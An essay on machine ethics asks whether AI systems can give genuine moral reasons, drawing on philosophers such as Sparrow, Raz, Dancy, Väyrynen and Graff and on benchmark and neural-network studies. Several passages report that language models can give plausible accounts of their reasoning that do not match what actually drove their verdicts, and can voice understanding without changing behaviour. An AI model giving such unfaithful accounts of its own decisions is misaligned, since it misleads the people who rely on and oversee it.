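On the balance test, a language model asked about the drowning child can easily write that you can make up for a missed dinner but can't undo a death. Most of the earlier systems can't give this kind of answer. The model doesn't need a fixed ranking of promises and rescues, and it can answer differently if the child has a grazed knee and the friend needs insulin.

Language models are less reliable at reasoning from morally relevant features than their fluency suggests. In MoReBench, the "logical process" criteria cover how an answer weighs and connects considerations. The 14 models tested met 47.9% of these criteria on average, their lowest score in the five categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, considered whether a chess team should use an AI tutor but didn't connect the players' reliance on the tutor with how well they would play in the next tournament.

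A language model may also give a sensible account of how it weighed the features that doesn't match what influenced its verdict. In their 2025 experiments, Kilov and colleagues had each model divide 100 points among the features it had found, and the judges compared how well the answers did this. This tests whether the points look reasonable, but not whether a feature with 60 points influenced the verdict more than one with 10. To test that, researchers would have to weaken each feature in turn and see when the verdict changed. Anyone can read the ranking that the bridge agent's rules used, but a language model's points are just more text it has produced.

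### Who is giving the reason

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2021) raises an objection that would remain even if a model passed all four tests. He imagines a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors stop treating Zack, he will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live for another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app that accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly.

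Sparrow expects most people to find this shallow. Nobody would object if Adam used an app to work out his mortgage payments, because anyone could do that calculation for him. But the decision about Zack is Adam's own, and so is any remorse that follows. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. Advice from someone who has faced a similar decision can help Adam see what is at stake. A machine has not lived a life, so Sparrow thinks it could offer at best "a shallow simulacrum of ethics".

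Adam is certainly shallow, but perhaps not because he used the app. He would be just as shallow if he telephoned the ethicists, did what they recommended and thought no more about it. He has no reason for the decision, because the app gave him only a verdict. Suppose the app had instead displayed a reminder that Zack, a utilitarian philosopher who argued for helping the greatest number, often put his own family first. Adam could check this against his memories and decide how much it matters. It would be equally relevant to the decision whether it came from a friend, a doctor or a machine.

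Sparrow accepts that facts can help with a moral decision, and that explaining a moral theory has the same value whoever does it. A machine that cites morally relevant features is mostly supplying facts, so his argument doesn't seem to count against it.

The argument is stronger when someone has to say how much those facts matter. A woman who once made the same decision about her own father can tell Adam that she regrets it, and her regret is some evidence of what he would be giving up. A language model can report that many people in his position have regrets. If it wrote "I know how hard this is", it would be claiming an experience it hasn't had, and Adam would be right to disregard the sentence.

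## Whether a rule or a theory can itself be a reason

People can also give disappointing reasons for doing the right thing. Suppose you have been in hospital for weeks, bored and lonely, and a man called Smith crosses town to visit you again. You tell him he is a good friend, and he replies that he always tries to do his duty. You take this for modesty at first, but eventually realise that he came because his moral principles required it, not because of you. Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, argues that modern ethical theories put all of us in Smith's position. We lose some of the friendship if we act on a theory that values it, but if we act on something else, our motives no longer match our values.

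Many of the machines so far would answer as Smith did, by reporting that a rule required the act or that a principle ranked it best. A patient would probably mind this answer less from a care robot than from Smith, because nobody expects the robot to be a friend. If the robot claimed to have come out of affection, it would fail the faithfulness test. But "Rule 3 required a visit" is still a flawed answer because it isn't about the patient, as "You hadn't eaten since yesterday" would be.

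The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man's motive is that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, Williams says he has "one thought too many". A machine may need that second thought, about permissibility. The bridge agent should check its rules before it starts across the bridge, and most people would want an armed robot to check even more carefully. But when someone asks a robot why it dived in to save a person, its answer shouldn't include the check, because permission to save someone isn't a reason to save them.

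### Rightness and the features behind it

If Smith's reason for visiting you shouldn't be that the visit is right, it should presumably be whatever makes the visit right, such as your loneliness. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, attributes a general version of this view to Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits, who hold that an act has moral worth if and only if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while mistakenly believing that this is wrong. On this view, Huck deserves credit because he responds to Jim as a person.

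The bridge agent resembles Huck in one respect. It goes to the rescue because someone is drowning, and it has no concept of rightness. It may not deserve credit, but it can give the kind of reason that Arpaly and Markovits have in mind.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an act's wrongness is a reason against it in addition to the features that make it wrong. In *The Opaqueness of Rules*, Hass quotes T. M. Scanlon's view that to call something valuable is only to say that it has other properties that provide reasons. If a holiday resort is good because it is pleasant, its pleasantness is the reason to go there, and its goodness is not an additional reason. Scanlon treats wrongness differently. In his theory, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and he thinks being unable to justify an act to others is itself a reason not to do it.

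Jonathan Dancy objects that a judgement that an act is right or wrong is a verdict on how the reasons balance, so it can't add anything to the balance. Suppose a robot gives the child's danger a weight of 8 and the promise a weight of 7, and concludes that it is right to stop. If the rightness of stopping then added 5, the score would be 13 to 7, and the robot would report a close case as a clear one. It would also have a new balance to judge, and a second verdict in favour of stopping might add another 5.

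Philip Stratton-Lake argues that Scanlon would do better to treat wrongness as he treats value. That seems right for a bare verdict such as "It would have been wrong". "I couldn't have justified it to the other patients" is a better answer, because it refers to particular people, and someone can ask what they would have objected to. But once the robot has given their objections, wrongness seems to add no further reason.

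### When an agreed rule is a reason

Rules are harder to dismiss than verdicts, because people often have good reason to follow a rule even when it doesn't give the best result. Joseph Raz (1999) argues in *Practical Reason and Norms* that a rule combines a reason to do what it requires with an "exclusionary reason", a reason not to act on some of the reasons against doing it.

Promises have the same structure, and Heuer uses them to explain it. You have promised to meet a friend for lunch, but you are a bit tired, and your neighbour is having a nice brunch. These are real reasons not to go, but your promise excludes them, so you shouldn't break it because of them. The promise doesn't exclude every reason, though, and an elderly relative's urgent need for help may defeat it. Exclusion is different from strength, since a trivial promise can exclude the brunch as a reason without being an especially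 weighty reason itself.

Suppose the patients on a ward have agreed that a care robot will answer ordinary calls in the order they come. Mr Reed calls for a glass of water, and a minute later Mrs Cole, who is nearer, calls for one too. The robot goes to Mr Reed first. If Mrs Cole complains, it can answer, "He called first, and you all agreed to take turns." This is a moral reason, because she benefited from the agreement when she called first yesterday, and it would be unfair to drop it today. The rule also lets patients predict when the robot will come. But if Mrs Cole were choking, the robot should go to her first, because the patients agreed to take turns only for ordinary calls.

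Excluded considerations still matter. In another of Heuer's examples, a parent promises to choose a school solely in the child's interests. If the best school is far away and expensive, the parent should still choose it, but the cost remains a burden, and the parent is lucky if the best school is cheap and nearby. The robot can therefore pass the balance test by telling Mrs Cole, "You were nearer, but we agreed that distance wouldn't decide it." The bridge agent's ranking has no equivalent of this, because it only records that one reason defeats another. A designer could get the same behaviour by hiding distances from the robot, but then the robot couldn't give Mrs Cole that answer.

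Heuer notes that Whiting argues there can be no reasons for or against acting on other reasons. If that is right, the agreement would have to count as an ordinary reason that outweighs a shorter walk. The answer to Mrs Cole would need different wording, but it would still be about fairness.

Raz acknowledges that rules are "opaque". Reasons normally indicate what is good about an act, but a rule that drivers must stop at red lights contains only the instruction to stop. Hass replies that legal rules aren't reasons in themselves and only restate reasons that we already have. Hass argues in part that whoever makes a rule has to choose it over the alternatives, and that people choose what they think is good in some way. Anyone who knows that a rule exists therefore knows that its maker saw some good in it.

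That is true but not very informative. Someone who hears "Rule 3 required it" can infer that the designer saw some good in rule 3, but not what that good was. The designer may also have been mistaken.

Adopting a rule can also change the facts. Before a country decides which side of the road to drive on, there may be no reason to prefer left or right. Afterwards, drivers expect everyone to keep to the chosen side. Hass could reply that the other drivers' safety is then the real reason to keep to that side, and Raz could reply that the rule is. On either view, a driverless car would give a good answer if it said, "Everyone here drives on the left, and the people coming towards me were relying on it."

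The existence of a rule can be a morally relevant feature of a situation if people have agreed to the rule or rely on it, as patients agreed to the queue and drivers rely on the traffic rules. If rule 3 exists only in the robot's memory, nobody has agreed to it or made plans around it, so the reason has to come from what the rule is about.

### What a principle stores and what it loses

The philosopher R. M. Hare defended principles as a way of storing moral thinking. Bench-Capon and Modgil's *Rules are Made to be Broken* quotes his recommendation to think deeply about important moral questions and then put the answer into a fairly general form, so that its "salient features may stand out" in a similar situation.

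Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, explains that such principles have to be fairly simple because people must be able to learn them and they must cover situations that differ in detail. Without them, we would be like someone who had forgotten how to drive and had to decide at every moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake. We would also be more likely to talk ourselves into a convenient lie.

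In one of Hare's examples, he has promised his children a picnic by the river when an old friend from Australia turns up in Oxford for the afternoon and wants to see the colleges. The two principles that conflict here pick out different features, the promise and the friend's bitter disappointment if nobody shows him round. A person who has learned these principles can therefore give reasons in terms of features. To settle the conflict, Hare uses what he calls "critical thinking". He looks for a judgement he could accept in the position of each person involved, and he believes this leads to the same answers as utilitarianism.

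A person who has learned a principle can often work out its purpose, but a machine may contain only the finished rule. This is the case with Bench-Capon's rule-following agents, whose designer does all the thinking. Bench-Capon and Modgil illustrate the problem with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule is meant to keep people in the park safe, and the park authority enforces it with bollards. When someone in the park has a heart attack, the bollards keep the ambulance out, and the person may die.

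Suppose the authority replaces the bollards with an automatic gate. How much the gate can report depends on how much of the rule's purpose the authority builds into it.

| Barrier | When the ambulance arrives | What it can report |
|---|---|---|
| Bollards | keep it out | nothing |
| A gate that refuses vehicles | keeps it out | "You are a vehicle." |
| A gate that refuses vehicles to protect people in the park, and can learn of emergencies | lets it in | "Vehicles are dangerous to people here, but someone will die without you." |

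"You are a vehicle" names a feature of the case, but it is a poor reason because vehicles matter here only when they affect people's safety. The crew can't dispute that they are in a vehicle, and the simpler gate doesn't contain the claim they could dispute, which is that keeping them out makes people safer.

Bench-Capon and Modgil conclude that agents should be able to reason from the values behind their rules and break the rules when necessary. But a gate that reconsidered the rule for every vehicle might start letting in careful drivers who were late for work. Parents who let their children run about in the park because no cars come in could then no longer rely on the rule. Raz's account suggests a compromise in which the gate stores the rule's purpose but excludes convenience as a reason for exceptions. It could then tell the commuter, "It would save you ten minutes, but people here rely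 on there being no cars."

### Why it is right, and why that counts

The purpose of a rule explains why a feature matters. In *Reasons and Moral Principles*, Väyrynen (2018) distinguishes this from explaining why an act is right or wrong. An act may be wrong because it was a lie, but someone can still ask why lying counts against an act at all. Similarly, it is right to stop because a child is drowning, but explaining why that counts requires a different answer, usually one drawn from a theory. A utilitarian might point to the well-being the child would lose, and a Kantian to the respect we owe every person.

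Väyrynen (2019), in *Reasons Why in Normative Explanation*, examines the philosopher Bradford Skow's distinction between levels of reasons, which shows how the two answers fit together:

- The child's danger is a reason why you ought to stop.
- The theory is a reason why *the child's danger is a reason why you ought to stop*.

It doesn't follow that the theory is a reason why you ought to stop. Skow treats laws of nature the same way. A law of physics helps to explain why a stone's impact broke a window, but the law didn't cause the break.

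Väyrynen suggests that this could save Kantians from "rule-fetishism". They can hold that someone acted wrongly because he lied to get out of trouble, and use Kant's test to explain why such a lie counts against an act. Smith could likewise visit because you are lonely, and use his theory only to explain why loneliness matters. This would satisfy Stocker only if your loneliness was what really moved Smith.

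Utilitarianism supplies a feature that a machine can give as a reason, as well as a principle for ranking acts. If utilitarianism is true, "This will leave people best off overall" explains why an act is right. "My principle ranked it highest" doesn't, even if the ranking is never wrong. Väyrynen's *Varieties of Normative Explanation* gives the example of a God who necessarily commands all and only the acts that maximise happiness. If those acts are right because they maximise happiness, they aren't right because God commands them. Likewise, they wouldn't be right because a perfectly programmed machine ranked them highest.

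Väyrynen (2021), in *Normative Explanation and Justification*, argues that a complete explanation of why an act is right must include features that help justify a response, such as doing the act. This condition explains why a bare score, or HERA's answer that refraining is "not morally bad", is not enough. It doesn't settle the dispute between Scanlon and Dancy, because Väyrynen leaves open whether rightness is itself a reason.

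Some philosophers doubt that principles explain anything. Selim Berker argues that a principle, if it is only a generalisation, depends on its instances. Each right act is already right because of its own features, so the principle adds nothing to the explanation. One reply compares moral principles to laws. Driving past a school at 50 miles an hour is illegal partly because there is a law against it, and perhaps acts are right or wrong partly because of moral principles. In that case, "Someone was drowning" would be only part of the explanation of why a rescue was right. It would still be a good answer in conversation, since people who share enough moral views can leave the rest unsaid.

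Another reply is that principles connect cases that seemed unrelated. Väyrynen (2024), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Normative Ethics*, argues that one moral fact can have two complete explanations, one that cites what brings it about and one that derives it from something more general. Suppose a machine that runs a shop refuses to raise the price of water after a flood. It could explain that its customers have nothing else to drink. It could also explain that a higher price would take advantage of people who can't refuse, which is also what is wrong with underpaying a desperate worker. The second explanation is more general, and so closer to a theory, but it is still about the customers.

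### Answering without a theory

The table shows the fullest answers each kind of system could give. We can be least sure that the language model's answers describe how it decided.

| System | Why was it right? | Why does that count? |
|---|---|---|
| Ant with deleted moves | no answer | no answer |
| Ant that weighs arguments | "You chose to play." | "Turning away someone who chose to play is just." |
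| HERA with the do-no-harm principle | "Pulling the lever would have caused a death." | "The death is bad, and an act must not cause anything bad." |
| GenEth | "You could come to harm without your medicine." | "Ethicists decided similar cases this way." |
| Machine with a Kantian plan | "You hadn't taken your medicine, and you had agreed to this." | no answer, though its programmer may have one |
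| Bridge agent | "Someone was drowning." | "A judge objected when I ignored it." |
| Language model | any feature it can describe | any theory it can describe |

A machine doesn't need a moral theory to explain why its act was right, and having one may not help. The bridge agent contains no such theory, yet it can explain why the rescue was right. HERA's deontological principle is a theory of sorts, but it can't supply a morally relevant feature.

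Particularists, who deny that morality depends on principles, would welcome this result, but their opponents can accept it too. Väyrynen distinguishes principles as standards, which explain why acts are right, from principles as guides, which people use to decide what to do. Even if danger is a reason only because some principle makes it one, an agent could respond to danger without containing that principle, just as a child can pull a friend out of a pond without knowing any moral theory.

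A theory would be more useful in situations nobody has prepared the machine for. If the bridge agent came across someone in a burning house, it would have no reason to help, because its rule covers only drowning. A principle about threats to life would cover both cases, provided the agent could recognise the threat.

When someone asks why danger counts, they are asking about morality in general, not about how the machine made its decision. The answer can come from the machine's designer or from a philosophy book. If the machine answers by citing a moral theory, it should not imply that it used the theory to decide unless it did. It may also be better for the machine not to offer a theory unprompted, since people who accept danger as a reason may reject the theory.

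## Where the list of relevant features comes from

The bridge agent would walk past a burning house because nobody has taught it that fire endangers people. The other symbolic systems also depend on someone to foresee what will be relevant. A modeller enters the consequences and utilities in HERA, an ethicist names GenEth's features, and a programmer writes the conditions of a Kantian plan. Barbara Herman's rules of moral salience would help only if someone wrote those too. A machine that found the relevant features itself could give reasons in situations that none of these people had foreseen.

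Joris Graff (2024), in *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, argues that no foreseeable machine will do this across the whole range of human life. Graff asks only whether a machine could reliably do the right thing, not whether it is conscious, and assumes for the sake of argument that people agree on what the right thing is. A good record doesn't prove reliability, because the machine may have been lucky. Graff therefore looks for the skill that would explain the record.

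### Moral sensitivity

Graff calls this skill "moral sensitivity", the practical ability to recognise which features of a situation matter morally and how. Graff draws the idea from John McDowell, David Wiggins, Stuart Hampshire and Martha Nussbaum, philosophers influenced by Aristotle.

All four deny that anyone could write the skill down as a complete set of rules. McDowell held that however carefully you drafted a moral code, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike you as wrong. Nussbaum's explanation is that a rule can refer only to features that could occur again, while some of what you owe a friend depends on a history you share with nobody else. Hampshire thought that no general description could cover everything in a situation.

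People can have a skill without being able to put it into words. Hampshire compares moral sensitivity to translating a text, and Nussbaum compares it to playing jazz. It also resembles perception. On this view, a good person can notice that a colleague feels humiliated much as you recognise a friend across the street, without having to work it out. Nussbaum still allows some use for rules, but a person needs moral sensitivity to know when to apply them.

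### Why fixed rules run out

Graff imagines a care robot whose elderly patient refuses his medicine. It might have a rule to alert the family whenever a refusal raises the risk of a fatal illness. But whether it should alert them depends on whether the patient is thinking clearly and whether his family is overbearing. A programmer could add the condition that the family be "appropriately concerned". The robot would then need rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show through their tone of voice, how often they visit and countless other things.

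Many people are also insensitive to morally relevant features, but Graff replies that we can correct a person by pointing out what they missed, whereas a new rule fixes only one kind of mistake and doesn't make the machine more sensitive in general. For example, if a judge objects that the bridge agent ignored a drowning person, the resulting rule won't help the agent respond to fires.

An answer drawn from an incomplete list can still be complete. Richard Holton makes a similar point about principles in his half of Cullity and Holton (2002), *Particularism and Moral Theory*. Even if no finite set of principles yields every true moral verdict, each verdict might still follow from some finite set. Holton compares this to arithmetic, where no finite set of axioms yields all the truths, but any one truth follows from some set of axioms. Similarly, a few features might fully justify each of a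 machine's decisions, although nobody could list in advance the features relevant to all its decisions.

### Features that change sides

Features already on the list also pose a problem, because according to Jonathan Dancy's "holism about reasons", the same feature can count for an act in one situation, against it in another and not at all in a third. *Moral Generalism* (Väyrynen 2006) gives standard examples. If you borrowed a book from a friend, you normally have a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from the library. The pleasure an act would give you usually counts in favour of it, but sadistic pleasure may count against it.

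GenEth can't represent such a change, because it gives each feature a permanent duty to either maximise or minimise it. Suppose a patient's enjoyment is one of the features to maximise, and the patient enjoys tormenting the man in the next bed. If a robot stopped him, it could report, "You were enjoying yourself, but he was suffering more." This answer fails the relevance test, even though it looks balanced, because it counts the patient's enjoyment in his favour.

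Dancy uses holism to argue for particularism, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on principles, but the two claims are separate. As Garrett Cullity points out in the other half of the paper, Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz deny both that exceptionless principles determine moral verdicts and that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defend such principles and are prepared to accept that features can vary in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, W. D. Ross seems to accept principles about single duties but not about what to do overall, whereas Dancy doubts both kinds.

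Writing moral rules for a machine is hopeless if particularism is true, but if holism is true and particularism is false, the programmer needs rules that account for when a feature stops being a reason or becomes a reason for the opposite choice.

### Rules about when a rule applies

The bridge agent's logic lets a stronger reason defeat a weaker one, but it has no way to cancel a reason. Knoks, in *Moral Principles*, gives the example of a dinner promise that someone extracted from you by threatening you. An agent that only ranks its rules would need a stronger rule against keeping such promises, and it would still count the promise as some reason to go. Knoks instead adds a "hedge", a list of conditions that cancel the rule:

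*promised* : {not *threatened*} → *dine*

The promise counts in favour of going to dinner unless someone got it by threatening you. If someone did, the hedge cancels, or "undercuts", the rule, so it can't outweigh any other rule. Among the remaining rules, stronger ones outweigh weaker ones, as they do for the bridge agent.

| Situation | Status of the promise | What the agent can report |
|---|---|---|
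| You promised a friend | it decides the matter | "I had promised." |
| You promised a friend, and a child is drowning | outweighed | "A child was drowning, and that mattered more than my promise." |
| Someone threatened you to get the promise | undercut | "They threatened me, so I had no reason to go." |

Knoks proves that ranking rules and listing exceptions are largely interchangeable, since a programmer can replace a ranking by listing whatever outweighs each rule as an exception to it. But the program should still keep the exceptions that outweigh a promise apart from those that cancel it, so that the agent's answers can reflect the difference, because you owe someone an apology only when the promise was outweighed.

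Someone still has to specify the exceptions that a hedged principle allows. Threats, fraud and manipulation can cancel a promise, and these exceptions have exceptions too. Väyrynen suggests that a coerced promise may carry some weight where the coercion is just, as it might be if a court made a man promise to stay away from his victim.

Väyrynen therefore puts the source of a feature's importance into the principle instead of a list of exceptions. A promise counts in favour of an act provided that keeping it would be the right kind of response to whatever makes promises matter. Depending on the theory, that might be the usefulness of promising as an institution or the expectations a promise creates. Suppose Mark manipulates Hannah into promising never to speak badly of him, however he treats her. On either theory, she has no reason to keep the promise, because keeping it wouldn't support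 a useful institution and she doesn't owe it to Mark to meet expectations he created in this way.

In a program, the hedge would become a function that takes the details of a promise and determines whether keeping it would serve that purpose. Such a function could handle exceptions that nobody had listed, and it would let the machine explain why promises count. But the programmer would have to choose a theory of promising, and the machine would have to judge which expectations are fair. Judging fairness is much harder than detecting a threat, and it seems to require the moral sensitivity that the rule was meant to replace.

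Cullity derives the exceptions from the reasons. A "presumptive reason" is a consideration that counts for or against an act unless something undermines it. Cullity's examples include that you would enjoy something, that someone needs it, that you would be lying, and that you would be making someone act against their will. Such a consideration loses its force when it involves an aim that conflicts with another norm on the list. You normally have a reason not to lie, because you should respect other people's pursuit of their aims. But if a murderer asks you where his intended victim is, his aim conflicts with the norm about other people's needs, so you have no reason not to lie to him.

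To use this idea, a machine would have to record what is being enjoyed and what was promised, then check both against its other norms. The bridge agent's labels, such as "drowning", are too simple for this. The check could also be circular. If two people are each trying to force the other to do something, whether one person's force is objectionable depends on whether the other's aim is bad, and vice versa.

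Unlike a strict holist, Cullity thinks that some considerations count in the same direction in every case. For example, making someone suffer for your own enjoyment always counts against an act, so a programmer could include it in the list without qualification.

Cullity's argument also suggests that a robot's answer can leave out the exceptions, even if its program checks them all, because explanations depend on what is normal. If the trees beside a vineyard usually flower before the harvest, their failure to flower may explain why birds damaged the grapes. But it explains nothing when the trees never flower that early, even if flowers would have kept the birds away. Similarly, a robot that keeps an ordinary promise can report, "I had promised", without adding that nobody had threatened it.

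### "Cruel" and the neutral facts

A programmer might hope to avoid long lists of features by using words that already pick out what matters. Philosophers call words such as "cruel", "kind" and "tactless" thick terms because they both describe and evaluate. Davis (2022), in *Thick concepts and reasons for action*, discusses Bernard Williams's claim that such concepts usually provide reasons. Whether an act is cruel depends on what someone did, and cruelty normally counts against an act. For instance, if kicking the cat would be cruel, that is a reason not to kick it.

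"It would have been cruel" is a better answer than "It would have been wrong". It excludes many other objections, such as that the act would have broken a promise, and someone can dispute it by arguing that the act would have been harsh but not cruel. So it passes the content test, but only just, because it doesn't specify what would have been cruel about the act. A better answer is "It would have hurt the cat, and only for my amusement", which does specify this. Cullity's reply to Crisp supports this preference for the plainer facts. Crisp thinks the ultimate reasons are ones we express with words for virtues, such as "prudent", but Cullity points out that people go to the pub because they would enjoy it, not because it would be prudent.

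Plain facts can explain very well why one act is cruel, but a list of them can't easily replace the word "cruel". Many particularists hold that evaluative concepts are "shapeless", meaning that no finite list of our neutral descriptions covers exactly the same cases. Väyrynen mentions a possible definition of cruelty as inflicting pain or distress on unwilling victims just for one's own enjoyment. This leaves out an official who lets a family wait for news of their missing son because telephoning them would be a nuisance. If we drop the enjoyment condition, the definition includes a teacher who upsets a student by giving a bad exam a failing grade. We could add "without good reason", but "good" is itself an evaluative term.

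Someone who understands cruelty can see what the official has in common with a person who kicks a cat. A machine with only the list of neutral facts doesn't have that pattern, so it can't extend it to the next case. As Cullity notes, though, the argument relies only on our not having suitable neutral concepts. It doesn't prove that a machine couldn't learn to classify cruel acts without a list.

Thick terms have their own problems as reasons. The same term can count against one thing and in favour of another. Davis points out that being extravagant with money may be bad, but a Christmas pantomime would be worse without extravagant costumes. People also reject some thick terms altogether. You may recognise the sort of language that others call "lewd" and see nothing wrong with it, in which case "It was lewd" gives you no reason to object.

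### A network that learned from 59 cases

Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting many numerical connections, might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. Marcello Guarini trained such networks to classify moral cases. Graff mentions an early network that learned from the judgements of 60 students and classified new cases with some accuracy.

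Guarini's later network received each case one phrase at a time. The phrases covered who acted (Jack or Jill), whether they killed someone or allowed someone to die, and a selection from six motives and eight consequences. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases to output 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones, then tested it on 267 cases. Between phrases, 24 units stored the values of the network's 24 internal units, so a motive could change how the network treated the killing before it. The network learned much faster when it received a verdict after each phrase instead of only at the end, and some versions learned only when they received a verdict after each phrase.

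Guarini then used the values of the 24 internal units as coordinates, placing each case in a 24-dimensional space. The permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along one direction. The training did not include information about which cases were alike, so the network learned these similarities as it learned to classify.

In one case, someone kills to escape a burden that was forced on them, which Guarini compares to abortion after rape. The network classified this as impermissible, but Guarini argues that, on a suitable measure of distance, the case's position in the network was closer to the permissible cases, which included allowing someone to die for the same motive. This might help explain how people can find two cases alike but judge them differently.

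Guarini concludes that contributory principles describe the network better than Dancy's holism does. On this interpretation, a feature such as killing always counts in the same direction, although its weight depends on the rest of the case. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* raises similar doubts about whether neural networks support Dancy.

The experiment can't settle whether moral reasons are holistic, because the network learned from verdicts that Guarini supplied. If the training cases had included features that count for an act in some cases and against it in others, the network might well have learned to treat them that way. It also didn't have to find the relevant features, because Guarini had already reduced each case to a few phrases, and the names Jack and Jill were probably the only parts it needed to ignore. The network outputs only a single number, so it doesn't give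 reasons, although someone could change a phrase and see whether the verdict changed.

### How a learner goes on

Graff accepts that larger networks can extract features from raw input, such as image pixels, so they might avoid the problem with fixed rules. The second half of the argument is about what these networks learn from their examples.

Graff's argument starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that any finite set of examples is consistent with indefinitely many ways of continuing. A teacher can add a rule to exclude the wrong ones, but a pupil can misinterpret the rule too. People still learn from a few examples because they share what he called a "form of life": they follow a pointing finger, find similar things outrageous or funny, and have had similar upbringings. Adults who correct a child also do more than call the act wrong. They may ask, "How would you feel if someone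 did that to you?", whereas the networks Graff has in mind receive only a label or a number.

Suppose a care robot learns from examples to stop a forgetful patient from buying food that contains gluten. It may have learned only to react to anything shaped like bread. If so, when the shop starts selling gluten-free bread, the robot will stop him from buying that too, and interfere with his choice needlessly. Image classifiers make comparable mistakes. A network can classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon after changes that people would hardly notice.

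More examples would help, but Graff doubts they would help enough. A moral situation can include sights, sounds and memories that people share, which are hard to put into training data. Society also changes, and a network trained before recreational drones became common can't have learned when they matter. If the network makes a mistake, its developers can only train it again, and it can't confirm that it has understood the point.

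### Whether this still holds for language models

Language models don't fit Graff's description of a learner very well. Their training text is full of explanations, rebukes, excuses and analogies, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that training on reasons can improve behaviour in situations quite unlike the training examples. A current model could read the label on the bread and explain that only gluten was the problem. It will also answer at length when asked to imagine the patient's point of view.

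A language model's answer is weak evidence of how it will behave. Graff thinks we judge other people's moral competence partly by signs such as how they present their reasons, and that these signs work only because we share a form of life. If a person replies "I see your point" in the right tone, we have some reason to expect them to do better next time. A language model has learned such replies from people's writing and can produce them whether or not its behaviour will change. GPT-5.2's explanation of why a car shouldn't swerve sounded principled, but the model chose to swerve when the men and women swapped places. Graff objected that networks gave no signs of understanding. Language models give many such signs, but we don't know how to interpret them.

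Graff's point about rich situations still partly holds. A model that reads a description of a case receives facts that someone has already selected, and the models in one experiment lost their advantage over the public when the relevant facts were harder to spot. The history between a patient and his family may not be written down anywhere. A new nurse wouldn't know it either, but could learn a good deal from a few visits. The worry about strange generalisation also still applies, since a sad but irrelevant story can shift a model's verdict.

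The argument no longer gives much reason to think that machines can't find morally relevant features, since they often do so about as well as members of the public. But it does give a reason not to assume that a model with a good list of features will act on that list in an unfamiliar case. Graff had already conceded that a learning machine might do as well as good people or better, and that the difficulty was knowing this in advance. Researchers can reduce that difficulty by changing one fact at a time and checking whether the verdict changes. This is more informative than a record of past successes, but they can do it only for cases they think of.

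Graff's *Decision-makers without Reasons*, a dissertation that Utrecht University accepted in March 2026, still holds that machines lack the skill of seeing what matters. It also makes the more radical claim that AI systems have no moral reasons at all, because they don't share our form of life, and that it is misleading to explain their outputs by citing motivating reasons. Graff's *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues against Baum and others who think that explainable AI can show a model's reasons.

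If this is right, a robot shouldn't claim that someone's danger moved it the way it would move a person. But its answer could still pass the faithfulness test, because experiments can show that the danger affected its decision whether or not the robot has reasons of its own.

### Where a short list may be enough

Graff doesn't want to abandon machine ethics. Rule-based machines might work in areas where designers can list nearly all the features that could matter and state without exceptions how they matter. Graff expects to find such areas mainly in what Hampshire called public morality, where people act for a government or another public body. An official should usually ignore personal relationships and appeal only to considerations that most people would accept.

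Disaster triage is Graff's best example. When there aren't enough resources to treat everyone at once, most countries already use checklists or decision trees to decide whom to treat first, and many people think this decision shouldn't depend on a particular doctor's intuitions. A machine that followed such a procedure could report the facts that put one patient ahead of another, because the procedure lists them.

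But public decisions can also require discretion. It is hard, for example, to write a rule that separates an honest mistake from fraud. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most had only made innocent mistakes on their paperwork. Several politicians and journalists partly blamed checklists and algorithms that left officials too little freedom to consider individual cases.

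Other considerations can override these rules of thumb. For example, driving may call for discretion, but Graff thinks we might still accept driverless cars that sometimes make the wrong moral decision if they save many lives.

For limited areas like these, the dissertation develops "numeric default logic", which builds on John Horty's default rules. It gives numbers to facts and rules, so several weak reasons can add up, and it can represent reasons that affect other reasons. Because the structure resembles a neural network, a program could learn the numbers with the method that trains such networks. Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff* explains that the moral rules themselves are fixed, while the system can learn from people how much each one weighs in a given situation. A triage system built this way might learn how much a patient's chance of survival should count against a long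 wait, but it couldn't learn to consider anything its rules leave out.
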